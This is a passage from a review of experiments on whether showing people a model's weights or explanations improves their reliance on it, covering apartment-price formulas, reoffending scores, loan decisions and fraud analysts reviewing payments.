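An additive formula that adds $350,000 for every bathroom overprices an apartment with more bathrooms than its residents need. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this weakness to test whether people catch the formula's mistakes. The last apartment in their first experiment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. Both formulas predicted the same price, which was far too high.

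Visible weights would seem to make this mistake easier to catch, because participants can see the whole explanation on one screen. Each bathroom adds $350,000 to the prediction, and the small flat has three. The researchers expected participants who saw the weights to do better, but they preregistered only that the groups would differ, not in which direction.

Instead, the two groups that saw the weights gave higher estimates, valuing the apartment at $1.48 million and $1.38 million on average, against $1.36 million and $1.25 million for the two groups that did not. All four groups gave higher estimates than the participants who had no formula. The apartment was invented, so there was no actual price to compare these estimates with. Calling the higher ones worse depends on the researchers' judgement that the formula overpriced the apartment, which is hard to dispute.

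The next-to-last apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the formulas overpriced it too. Participants with a formula were less accurate on this apartment than participants without one, and those who saw the weights were less accurate than those who did not. The groups did not differ reliably on the preregistered measure, the distance from the formula's prediction, which may be because two bathrooms are not odd enough to stand out.

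Participants in the first experiment might have relied heavily on the formula because New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore divided prices by ten to bring them near the national median, and recruited 750 new participants. This time they predicted the direction of the effect beforehand. As before, participants who saw the weights stayed closer to the formula's inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment.

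### Predicting first and flagging unusual cases

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, and the fourth was an attempt to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of visible weights on catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they met the formula | No detectable effect |
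| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no detectable effect with it |

The third experiment aimed to measure reliance more precisely. A final estimate close to the formula's prediction may mean that the participant moved towards it, or that they held that view all along. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore collected a first estimate and calculated the weight of advice:

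weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |formula's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved a third of the way, so their weight of advice is 0.33. Participants who saw two weights moved no further towards the prediction than those who saw the eight-factor formula with its weights hidden. Labelling the formula a "human expert" did not change how closely participants followed it. On the two odd apartments, participants with visible weights were now as good at correcting the formula as the others.

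Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is attention, since participants who had to price an apartment on their own had already looked at its bedrooms and bathrooms before they saw any formula. The second is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's own guess of what the formula would predict. Those who saw two weights guessed well, so they had a number near the inflated prediction in front of them when they gave their own estimate. Those who saw no weights wrongly assumed that the formula would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw their own first estimate.

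Comparing the experiments doesn't settle the matter, because the third also dropped the guessing step and cut the practice from ten apartments to three. The fourth was designed to separate the two reasons. It removed the guess, and therefore that anchor, and used only the two-factor formula. On the odd apartments, half of the participants saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into account. A second invented apartment was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

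| Average estimate | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, participants who saw the weights still corrected the model less than those who did not, so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the difference. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly on either apartment. This pattern is consistent with the weights drawing attention away from the apartment itself, which the researchers call information overload.

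The evidence for that view is indirect. The researchers did not record where participants looked or ask them to think aloud, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether those who corrected the price understood why it was wrong. The preregistered tests compared visible and hidden weights separately with and without the warning, but did not test whether the warning narrowed the gap. On the smaller apartment, a difference of $50,000 remained. Besides directing attention to the layout, the message told participants that it should affect their answer.

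Surprise might also explain the results of the first two experiments. Participants who expected a lower prediction and then saw a very high one had a reason to look again, whereas those who could work out the prediction in advance saw what they expected. If so, an operator who understands a formula well may be less likely to notice an absurd result, because it follows from the weights. Surprise can be at most part of the explanation, since the harm persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess.

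Asking for an unaided judgement first has some support outside the property market. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people who saw an AI's explanation before they could make their own diagnosis tended to defer to the AI more. Remedies are more complicated to apply to risk scores, because a first judgement takes time on every case and flagging unusual cases requires someone to define what counts as unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, and hiding the weights until the user asks for them, but they tested neither idea.

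### Planned and unplanned analyses

The test for harm on the three-bathroom apartment was preregistered in each of the first three experiments, and the harm appeared again in the fourth, so this finding is much firmer than some others in the series.

In the first experiment, participants who saw the two weights expressed slightly more confidence in the formula (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale) than those who saw the eight-factor version with its weights hidden, but they did not follow it more closely. The confidence comparison was unplanned, and the second experiment did not reproduce the difference.

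Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues announced in advance that they would analyse the accuracy of people's estimates, but they did not predict which group would do best. In the first experiment, the overall comparison of the four groups fell just short of significance. The researchers then noticed in the charts that the group shown eight weights looked worse than the rest, and when they tested it against the other three, they found a significant difference. A test chosen after seeing the results is more likely to produce a false positive. However, the same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The group also did worst at guessing the formula's prediction and strayed furthest from it in both experiments.

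Besides overload, the negative weight that the eight-factor formula gave to the total number of rooms could explain this result. The weight was negative because the formula already counted bedrooms and bathrooms, but a participant could easily take it for a mistake and trust the formula less. That would be the same error as reading the negative weight for age in the wage formula as a causal claim. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say their design cannot exclude this possibility. The remedy depends on the cause, because fewer weights would help with overload, while a misleading sign would need to be explained or avoided by using a different formula.

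### The same model as points or as rules

The apartment experiments varied whether people saw the weights, but another set of experiments showed people the same model in different forms. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman compared a points score with a set of logical rules in disjunctive normal form, a list of conditions joined by "or", each of which may combine several facts with "and".

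The invented court score shows how the two forms can be equivalent. It gives 2 points for a pending charge, 3 for an earlier missed date and 1 for being under 23. Flagging everyone with 3 points or more is the same as flagging everyone who either has an earlier missed date or has a pending charge and is under 23.

In the experiment, participants nevertheless relied more on the points score than on the rules, and they made more costly errors with it. Skirzynski and colleagues then made the score look more complicated by using weights that were not whole numbers. In the court example, this would be like changing 2, 3 and 1 to 2.1, 3.2 and 1.3 and raising the threshold to 3.1, which still flags the same people. With the more complicated-looking score, participants behaved much as they had with the rules.

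Participants relied more on the small whole numbers although the model had not improved, which is a concern for designers who round weights into points. They may have done so because a tidy sum looks finished. A total of 3 points does not show which combination of facts produced it, whereas a rule states the exact combination that triggered the flag, so a reader can ask whether it makes sense for the person in question. The experiment does not establish this explanation, and the effect of the decimals suggests that perceived difficulty also plays a part.

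People can rely more on a model without relying on it too much. To measure overreliance, the workshop paper *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compares people's decisions with those that would have been rational given the information available, controlling for each person's prior beliefs. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than was reasonable, and the extent varied between models that experts would consider equally easy to interpret. Skirzynski and colleagues conclude that transparency is at present "counterproductive" for appropriate reliance. That conclusion seems too broad to rest on their results alone, since the apartment experiments found no general increase in reliance, only a failure to correct an unusual error. But both lines of work are evidence against the assumption that a readable model protects people from its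 mistakes.

### Simple algorithms and lists of factors

Visible weights can also lead people to use an algorithm's advice less. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, gave laboratory participants identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and transparency. Participants who thought the algorithm was too simple for the task used its advice much less than those who thought it was appropriate. Those who thought it was too complex used the advice about as much as the latter group did.

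Many risk scores could provoke this reaction. A tool that adds up points for a few facts can be about as accurate as a far more complex one, but an experienced judge who sees how it works may find it insultingly crude. If the judge then disregards a score that is better than their own estimate, the display has caused underreliance. Hiding the weights would avoid this reaction but would let people believe the tool is more sophisticated than it is.

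The apartment experiments showed no such effect, although a formula that used only two of the eight available facts might well have seemed too simple to participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that participants might have viewed the formula differently if they had known that the other six facts would not make it more accurate. The practice round may also have helped, since participants saw ten predictions beside the actual prices and could judge the formula by its results.

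Operators with private information may benefit more from a list of factors alone than from the weights. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested such a list in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They suspected that people average their own prediction with an algorithm's in the same proportions every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, a manager expects 140, and the manager always averages the two forecasts, which gives 120. If the extra 40 units reflect a local festival that the algorithm does not account for, the best estimate may be 140, and the manager's answer is 20 units too low because it follows the algorithm too closely. If they reflect only the manager's optimism, the best estimate is 100, and the answer is 20 units too high because it does not follow the algorithm closely enough.

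In an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for products, Balakrishnan and his co-authors found that people did lean towards this fixed average. In a second experiment, participants who learned which factors the algorithm used were better at deciding when to depart from it, and their prediction error fell by about a quarter. They still could not see how the algorithm weighted those factors, so visible weights did not cause this gain. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, instead of averaging it with their own prediction, which reduced the error by about a third.

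This benefit has the strongest theoretical support, and it appeared under the conditions theory predicts. The participants knew something that the algorithm lacked, and the list showed them what it was. In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the two-factor formula could also see that it didn't use six of the facts they had. But those facts added almost nothing to the formula's accuracy on ordinary apartments, so participants had little to gain from knowing that it left them out.

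The remedy in the third demand experiment also partly conflicts with the advice to predict first. Operators who have written down their own estimate of the risk may be tempted to average it with the score, though much of their estimate will rest on facts already included in the score. It may be safer for operators to first note what is unusual about the case, before seeing the score and without giving a numerical estimate of the risk. None of these experiments tested that approach.

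### Why the older and newer results differ

Learning how cues relate to an outcome helped the baseball students, but seeing the weights did not help the participants who priced apartments and made them somewhat worse on the unusual cases. One explanation is that weights help people who must make their own predictions but distract those who are already given one.

A small pilot for the third apartment experiment supports the first half of this explanation. For each apartment, participants estimated a price, saw the formula and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Those who saw the two weights soon began to make first estimates that were closer to the formula's predictions, before seeing them. They had apparently learned the weights and were applying them unaided, much as the baseball students did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed first estimates that the display had not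 influenced, so they redesigned the experiment to prevent this. Such learning should improve first estimates for ordinary apartments, where the formula was more accurate than people were.

The eight-weight case fits the explanation less well. In the first experiment, participants had to guess the formula's output before it appeared. Showing them the weights helped when there were two but not when there were eight. This task differs from guessing the price, but the result suggests that people predicting without the formula's answer benefit only from weights they can apply.

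The second half of the explanation covers two different effects. On ordinary apartments, the weights were redundant, as the account of the ideal reasoner predicts, and accuracy differed little between presentations of the formula. Distraction isn't needed to explain this. The only evidence for distraction comes from the unusual apartments, where the weights included a useful clue, the price of a bathroom, but participants who saw it corrected the formula less than those who didn't.

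That result also counts against the view that a display reduces overreliance whenever it makes an error easy to check. People could have checked the price of the third bathroom in seconds, but people have to suspect an error before they check for one, and seeing the weights did not make them suspicious. The highlighted path in the maze experiments showed where the mistake was, whereas a list of weights looks the same for an absurd case as for an ordinary one.

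Timing could also explain the conflicting results. The baseball students studied their feedback before they returned to the task, whereas the apartment participants had the weights beside every case. If the weights do harm by competing for attention, training staff on them in advance might preserve the benefit without the harm, even if the staff later work with a score.

Testing this explanation against the alternatives would take an experiment with four groups: one that sees the weights, one that sees the prediction, one that sees both and one that sees neither. For the explanation to hold, the weights would have to help people who see no prediction and harm people who do. The explanation fits the existing results but has not been tested directly, because the apartment experiments had every group except the one with only the weights, and the baseball experiments showed no predictions from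 a formula.

### From apartment prices to risk decisions

The participants in the apartment experiments were Americans recruited on the online platform Mechanical Turk. They received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50, with no bonus for accurate estimates. In the maze experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when a correct one paid more, so the flat payment may have made participants less vigilant than staff with a professional reputation to protect. But staff with many cases and little time may not be much more vigilant.

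The order of the apartments may also have made people less attentive. In the first experiment, participants saw 20 ordinary apartments, counting the practice round, before the first odd one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the odd ones last because people trust a model less after seeing it fail. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues question findings of overreliance from such studies. They argue that a long series of similar tasks may make people complacent and does not reflect many real decisions. Some real decisions do come in a long series, such as those of a caseworker who screens referrals all day, but a judge in a serious case may have an hour for one defendant.

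Participants were predicting a price, so someone with doubts could take $100,000 off the formula's figure. An operator often has to choose between two actions, so a small doubt about a score may change nothing, and a slightly larger one may reverse the decision. Participants also learned the true price after each practice apartment. Operators get much less feedback. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never finds out whether that person would have come to court.

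It also takes no training to see that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is unusual. Errors in a risk score, such as a missed court date that a clerk recorded by mistake, are usually harder to recognise. Experiments with lay participants cannot show whether experience would help operators notice these errors or whether the weights would distract operators from them even more.

These experiments can establish that showing people the weights of a sound and simple formula does not by itself improve their judgement, and can make it worse in the cases where a human check is most needed. The effect may be much larger or smaller among judges or caseworkers.

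The same weights can still be very useful for tasks other than pricing an apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted a case that would make their own formula fail, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They add that policy makers may demand transparency from models that help judges decide, to make sure the models don't use race or a proxy for race.

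## Experiments that explain single scores to lay participants

The apartment experiments showed people a formula's fixed weights, whereas tools built on complex models usually show how much each factor contributed to one person's score. Researchers have tested such explanations on members of the public who judge real defendants, borrowers or census respondents. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study needs to compare people who see a prediction with an explanation to people who see the same prediction without one. If the comparison group sees no prediction, any difference could come from the prediction itself.

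### Reoffending and income

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 300 workers from Mechanical Turk. Half judged whether defendants in the COMPAS data had reoffended within two years, and the other half judged whether people in American census data had a high income. Within each half, a third had no help, a third saw a yes-or-no prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone judged 50 people after ten practice cases and learned after each answer whether it was right.

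The explanation was an anchor, a short rule that settles the prediction whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the invented court score flags everyone with 3 points or more. The anchor for the 30-year-old with a pending charge and an earlier missed date would be "earlier missed date", because that factor alone adds 3 points. The anchor would leave out the pending charge, which adds 0.8 to his log-odds and would appear in a full list of contributions.

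On the income task, where the model was right 84% of the time, participants who saw its predictions did better than those who had no help. Adding the anchor made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, the model was right 69% of the time and unaided participants were right 64% of the time, and neither the prediction nor the explanation raised accuracy significantly. Most participants would have done better by copying the model, and only 14 of the 200 who saw its predictions beat it.

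Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when the model was wrong. The explanation did not improve that sense, make them more confident or noticeably slow them down. Alufaisan and colleagues argue that low statistical power does not explain these results. But they planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, and with 50 people in each group they could easily have missed a gain of less than about 5 percentage points on the reoffending task.

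A larger experiment two years later used a display closer to those of real tools. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, asked 559 online participants to each rate 30 defendants from 0 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another also saw the model's score. Two more groups saw the profile, the score and a SHAP explanation. One of these saw every factor, split into a list of those that raised the risk above the model's average and a list of those that lowered it. The other saw only the strongest factor in each direction. The lists showed the factors in order but gave no figures.

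The last two groups saw counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the defendant's profile that would change the score from high risk to low or medium risk, or the reverse. In one group any of the model's six factors could change, and in the other only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy with a prediction score, calculated for each defendant as

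prediction score = 1 − (stated risk − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. A stated risk of 70% earns 0.91 if the person reoffends and 0.51 if they do not. The model averaged 0.80.

| What participants saw besides the profile | Average prediction score | Share closed of the gap between unaided people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score alone | 0.76 | 56% |
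| Score and all factors in two ranked lists | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and the strongest factor in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change any factor | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals limited to three factors | 0.74 | 38% |

All five groups did better than people who saw only the profile, but no explanation significantly improved on the score alone. Someone who answered 5 for every defendant without reading the file would score 0.75, because the squared error would always be 0.25. Most participants did about as well as that, so they had little predictive skill for an explanation to improve. Participants still rated most explanations moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not predict better.

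### When the prediction is wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues then looked only at cases where the model's high or low score did not match what the defendant went on to do. In these cases, the counterfactuals that could change any factor led to better predictions than the unexplained score, but the ranked contributions did not.

This is weaker evidence of error-catching than it seems. One person reoffending despite a low score does not prove the score wrong. Any display that moves people away from the model will also appear to help in this subset, because the researchers selected cases where doing so brings the estimate closer to the outcome. Across all cases, the group with these counterfactuals closed less of the gap than the group with the score alone, as one would expect if the counterfactuals encouraged departures from the model in general.

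Contributions may work better when people know something about the subject. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared a task about predicting reoffending (782 participants) with one about using data on an area to predict whether its main trees were spruce or fir (561 participants). In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending. In the experiment, each participant made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer, 32 times. The control group saw no explanation. The others saw one of four kinds: the importance of each factor, each factor's contribution to the prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals.

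*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) appears to summarise these results. None of the explanations helped people match their trust to the model's performance on the unfamiliar task, and two of the four helped slightly on the familiar one. A plausible reason is that people can check a factor's contribution only if they have some idea of what effect it should have. The small gain has not been reliable, though, since ranked contributions did not help participants when scores were wrong in the 2023 reoffending experiment.

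### Trust, feedback and explanations that people can manipulate

Ahn and colleagues also compared explanations with telling people how each case turned out. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, people estimated the chance that a couple who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then revised the estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. One group saw bar charts of which factors influenced the model's predictions overall, another saw charts for the couple in question, and a third saw neither. Half of each group learned the outcome after each couple.

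Outcome feedback made people move further towards the AI's prediction in both experiments. The explanations had smaller effects, which were not reliable in both experiments. These effects also depended on how the researchers treated cases where the person and the AI already nearly agreed. Overall and case-specific charts did not differ in their effect on trust. This is one of the few direct comparisons between explaining a whole model and explaining one prediction, although a chart of overall importance, unlike weights, does not give the reader a formula to apply.

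Neither feedback nor explanations improved accuracy much, even though the AI was more accurate than people on average. Operators seldom get such feedback in practice.

People might learn more from an explanation they can interact with than from a fixed chart. An operator who has the weights of an additive score can work out how a different input would change the risk, and interactive software can let users do the same with a complex model. Liu, Lai and Tan tested interactive explanations on three prediction tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021). They included cases unlike those the model was trained on, where models tend to do worse and human help should be more useful.

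Participants found the AI's assistance more useful with interactive explanations, but their performance improved little. Liu, Lai and Tan warn that interaction may reinforce people's biases. For example, a user who suspects that youth drives offending might change the age, see the prediction move, and stop there. In *Expl(AI)ned* (2021), Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz found signs of a similar confirmation bias with LIME explanations, which changed how people themselves weighed information. The 2025 delegation experiments by von Zahn and others were more favourable to explanations.

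### How people read contributions

Most of these experiments record what people decided but not how they used the explanation. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people used it. They first asked 20 university students to think aloud while guessing a model's prediction, such as whether it would label a wine as high or low quality, from five facts about the case. The students saw two of three displays: the facts alone, the facts with unsigned importance bars, or the facts with contributions, drawn as red and blue bars for and against a label.

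All the students who saw contributions added up the bars roughly by eye. Many looked only at the longest bars unless the sides seemed close, in which case they also considered the shorter ones. One student counted which colour appeared more often.

These shortcuts can give different results. For a 30-year-old whose only factor in the invented score is an earlier missed date, the contributions relative to the average person are +0.90 for the missed date, −0.32 for having no pending charge and −0.10 for not being under 23.

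| How the operator reads the bars | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Looks at the longest bar | Well above average risk |
| Counts the bars on each side | Below average risk, by two to one |
| Adds the contributions (+0.48) | Above average risk |
| Adds them to the average log-odds of −1.28 | A risk of 31%, against 22% at the average log-odds |

Only the last reading gives the actual risk, and it requires a starting value that many displays omit. An operator who sees the score next to the bars does not need to add them up, but may still use the longest bar to judge what the score is about.

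Unsigned bars led students to use more varied methods, some of them mistaken. Some students recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important factors. Others treated importance as a fact about the wine, and reasoned that one label applied whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol. A few gave up on the explanation. One student had tried to follow the bars but found the resulting guesses "sometimes wrong anyway".

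Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran the task online with 335 people, using data on wine, forests and incomes. Participants who saw contributions guessed the model's predictions better than those who saw only the facts. After the researchers removed the explanations, people who had practised with them still did better than people who had never had them, so they had learned something about the model. Judging by computer models of the participants' reasoning, only 32–65% of those trained on contributions kept adding up remembered effects, while the others relied on a few facts that seemed generally important. Among people with unsigned bars on the screen, 22–35% apparently ignored them.

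These figures probably overstate the displays' benefit. The researchers excluded another 165 people, about a third of everyone they recruited for this part, for failing questions about how to read the screen. An agency cannot screen out its staff in this way, though it can train them. Participants were also guessing the model's output, not the true answer, so better guesses show that they understood the model but not that they would catch its mistakes. In the first apartment experiment, understanding the formula did not help participants catch its mistakes.

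Contributions are also easier to use than weights, because the software has already multiplied each weight by its input and the reader only has to add the results. In the apartment experiment, readers had to do the multiplication themselves, and seeing eight weights made guessing harder. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated participants with up to nine facts, extra facts made contributions more helpful for guessing the prediction. That result still needs testing on people, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about long lists of contributions apply to long lists of weights.

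### What reviews of many experiments found

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review, tries to reconcile these mixed results. In some experiments, people made better decisions with explanations than without them, but they may just have followed an accurate AI more blindly. In many others, explanations made people's reliance on the AI less appropriate. People and AI together outperformed either alone in some experiments, but the review's subtitle calls this rare. Its title suggests the same condition as the maze experiments, that people must be able to use the explanation to verify the answer. A list of contributions to a reoffending score seldom lets them do this.

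In 2022, Nitsche, Kühl, Vössing and two co-authors combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, because some had reported better decisions with explanations and others only negligible effects. They found that people who saw explained predictions did better than people without AI, but no better than people who saw only the predictions. The experiments by Alufaisan and by Ibrahim show the same pattern for judgements about individual people.

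Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a compatible result in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses arose in decision-making tasks. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to this result.

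The meta-analysis's standard is demanding, since people can improve a great deal with AI's help and still fall short of the AI. It also averages experiments with different tasks, participants and models, so a benefit limited to certain explanations could disappear in the average. It covers many kinds of explanation and cannot settle whether fixed weights help an operator who has private information. Still, it makes it hard to defend displaying contributions on the ground that explanations generally improve decisions.

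### Sensitive factors and overrides

An agency may also want to show the factors so that operators can notice when a score relies on race, gender or a stand-in for them. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Participants inferred people's occupations from short biographies, using an AI's recommendation and highlights showing the words it was based on.

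Which recommendations participants overrode depended on the words highlighted. When the words were clearly linked to gender and irrelevant to the job, participants considered the AI less fair and overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants relied on the AI in a way that reinforced stereotyped errors. Highlighting a sensitive factor can thus make outcomes more equal, and highlighting words that seem relevant can make them less equal, but neither kind of highlighting helped participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

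In the 2023 reoffending experiment, participants saw each defendant's race and gender, though the model used neither. Every group of participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale for people who saw only the score, and up to 0.59 points for people who also saw an explanation. Some participants wrote that they expected an algorithm to be racially biased, and one said they had lowered its scores for Black defendants for that reason.

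Such a correction could be justified, but how much participants relied on the model bore no relation to how unequal its false alarms were in the cases they had seen. No explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in the participants' own false alarms. When asked afterwards, only people who had seen all the ranked contributions judged the model's fairness with some accuracy. However, Ibrahim and colleagues ran many such tests, so this single positive result could be due to chance.

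An explanation can also conceal a sensitive factor. Software that explains a complex model often fits a simpler formula to the model's predictions. If two factors usually occur together, a formula that uses one can imitate a model that uses the other. In a city where most residents of each district share an ethnic background, a formula based on postcode would reproduce most of the predictions of a model based on ethnicity. The formula would pass a test of accuracy but mislead readers about whether the model uses ethnicity.

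In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built misleading explanations of a model for bail decisions and showed them to participants who knew the field. Explanations that left out the sensitive factors persuaded people to trust a model they would have rejected had they known which factors it used. The 2024 experiment with biographies supports the broader point that people judge a model by how acceptable the displayed factors look.

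This deception is possible because the explanation is separate from the model. An agency that publishes the actual weights of an additive score cannot hide a factor in the same way, since the operator sees the formula that produces the score. But someone reading the weights may still not realise that a factor such as postcode stands in for ethnicity. People object more easily to a protected characteristic when the model uses it openly, but researchers know much less about whether people can recognise a proxy.

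### People who take the prediction and decline the explanation

Unlike the experiments described so far, which showed participants the explanation, Chan's loan experiment let many participants choose whether to see it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk prediction for two unemployed borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

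Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Chan found that the second group was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations, particularly when the explanation was offered as a check on sensitive factors. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, which supports Chan's view that the avoidance was wilful ignorance rather than a dislike of extra reading.

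Participants who learned from the explanation that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Chan also asked other people to judge the loan officers. They imposed penalties 51% higher on officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the assessment.

Chan's second experiment removed the fairness question and measured how much people valued an explanation when they wanted to predict repayment accurately. An AI labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants first stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

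This private information should have made the explanation more valuable, because the certificate is a good reason to discount the label only if the gap caused it. Without the explanation, participants cannot tell whether it did, and may adjust for a gap that the AI never counted against the borrower. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, perhaps because they felt that they now understood the case. It rose, by 23.7%, only when a short tutorial took them through the reasoning.

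Online participants with a dollar at stake may behave differently from bank staff, who answer to auditors and may have to record their reasons. But self-interest did not cause the mistake in the second experiment, since participants who wanted to predict well had good reason to value the explanation. An operator who knows why a client stopped working could just as easily fail to ask whether the score had counted the gap in employment.

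## Experiments with trained professionals

Unlike most online participants, professionals have experience of similar cases and firm views about what matters in them. Their experience could help them notice when a score is wrong, but their views could also lead them to reject a correct score. The experiments closest to risk scoring come from fraud detection, where a model scores every purchase and analysts review the doubtful ones.

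### Fraud analysts and a working risk score

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model, a variant of a random forest, gives each payment a fraud score, and the analysts see the payments whose scores are least certain.

The analysts first judged payments from the details alone. In the second stage they also saw the score, and in the third they also saw the six largest contributions to it, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green. LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models made of decision trees) calculated these contributions. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guesses would have been right 50% of the time.

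| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 36% | 60 seconds |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 45 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 50 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 46 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 43 seconds |

The score seemed to reduce the analysts' accuracy to little better than chance, and the contributions seemed to reverse much of that fall. But the fall was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the recovery was not significant. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

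The three methods gave the analysts different reasons for the same scores. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had only about half of their displayed factors in common. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available factors, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because an explanation that names the same factor almost every time reveals little about a particular payment. Fixed weights have the same limitation because they don't change from case to case.

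### The same analysts with a realistic fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer, but with payments the analysts had not seen. They kept the real 15% fraud rate among reviewed payments and used 500 payments in each condition. Analysts could now also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers added two placebo conditions, one displaying random factors and the other displaying irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of an IP address.

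Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because it treats a missed fraud and a blocked customer as equally bad, whatever the payment is worth. Their measure is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, it becomes:

revenue lost = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked genuine payments) / (4 × value of all genuine payments)

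The cost of 3 covers the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. A genuine payment counts as 4, which is 1 for the present purchase plus 3 for the customer's future purchases. Blocking it costs 0.8, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the present sale (0.5) and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.3).

A less accurate analyst can lose a business less money. Suppose that 15 of 100 payments, each worth $100, are fraudulent. An analyst who approves them all is right 85% of the time but loses $4,500 of a possible $34,000 (13.2%). An analyst who catches 8 of the frauds but blocks 10 genuine customers is right 83% of the time and loses $2,900 (8.5%).

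| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
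| Details, score and random factors | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

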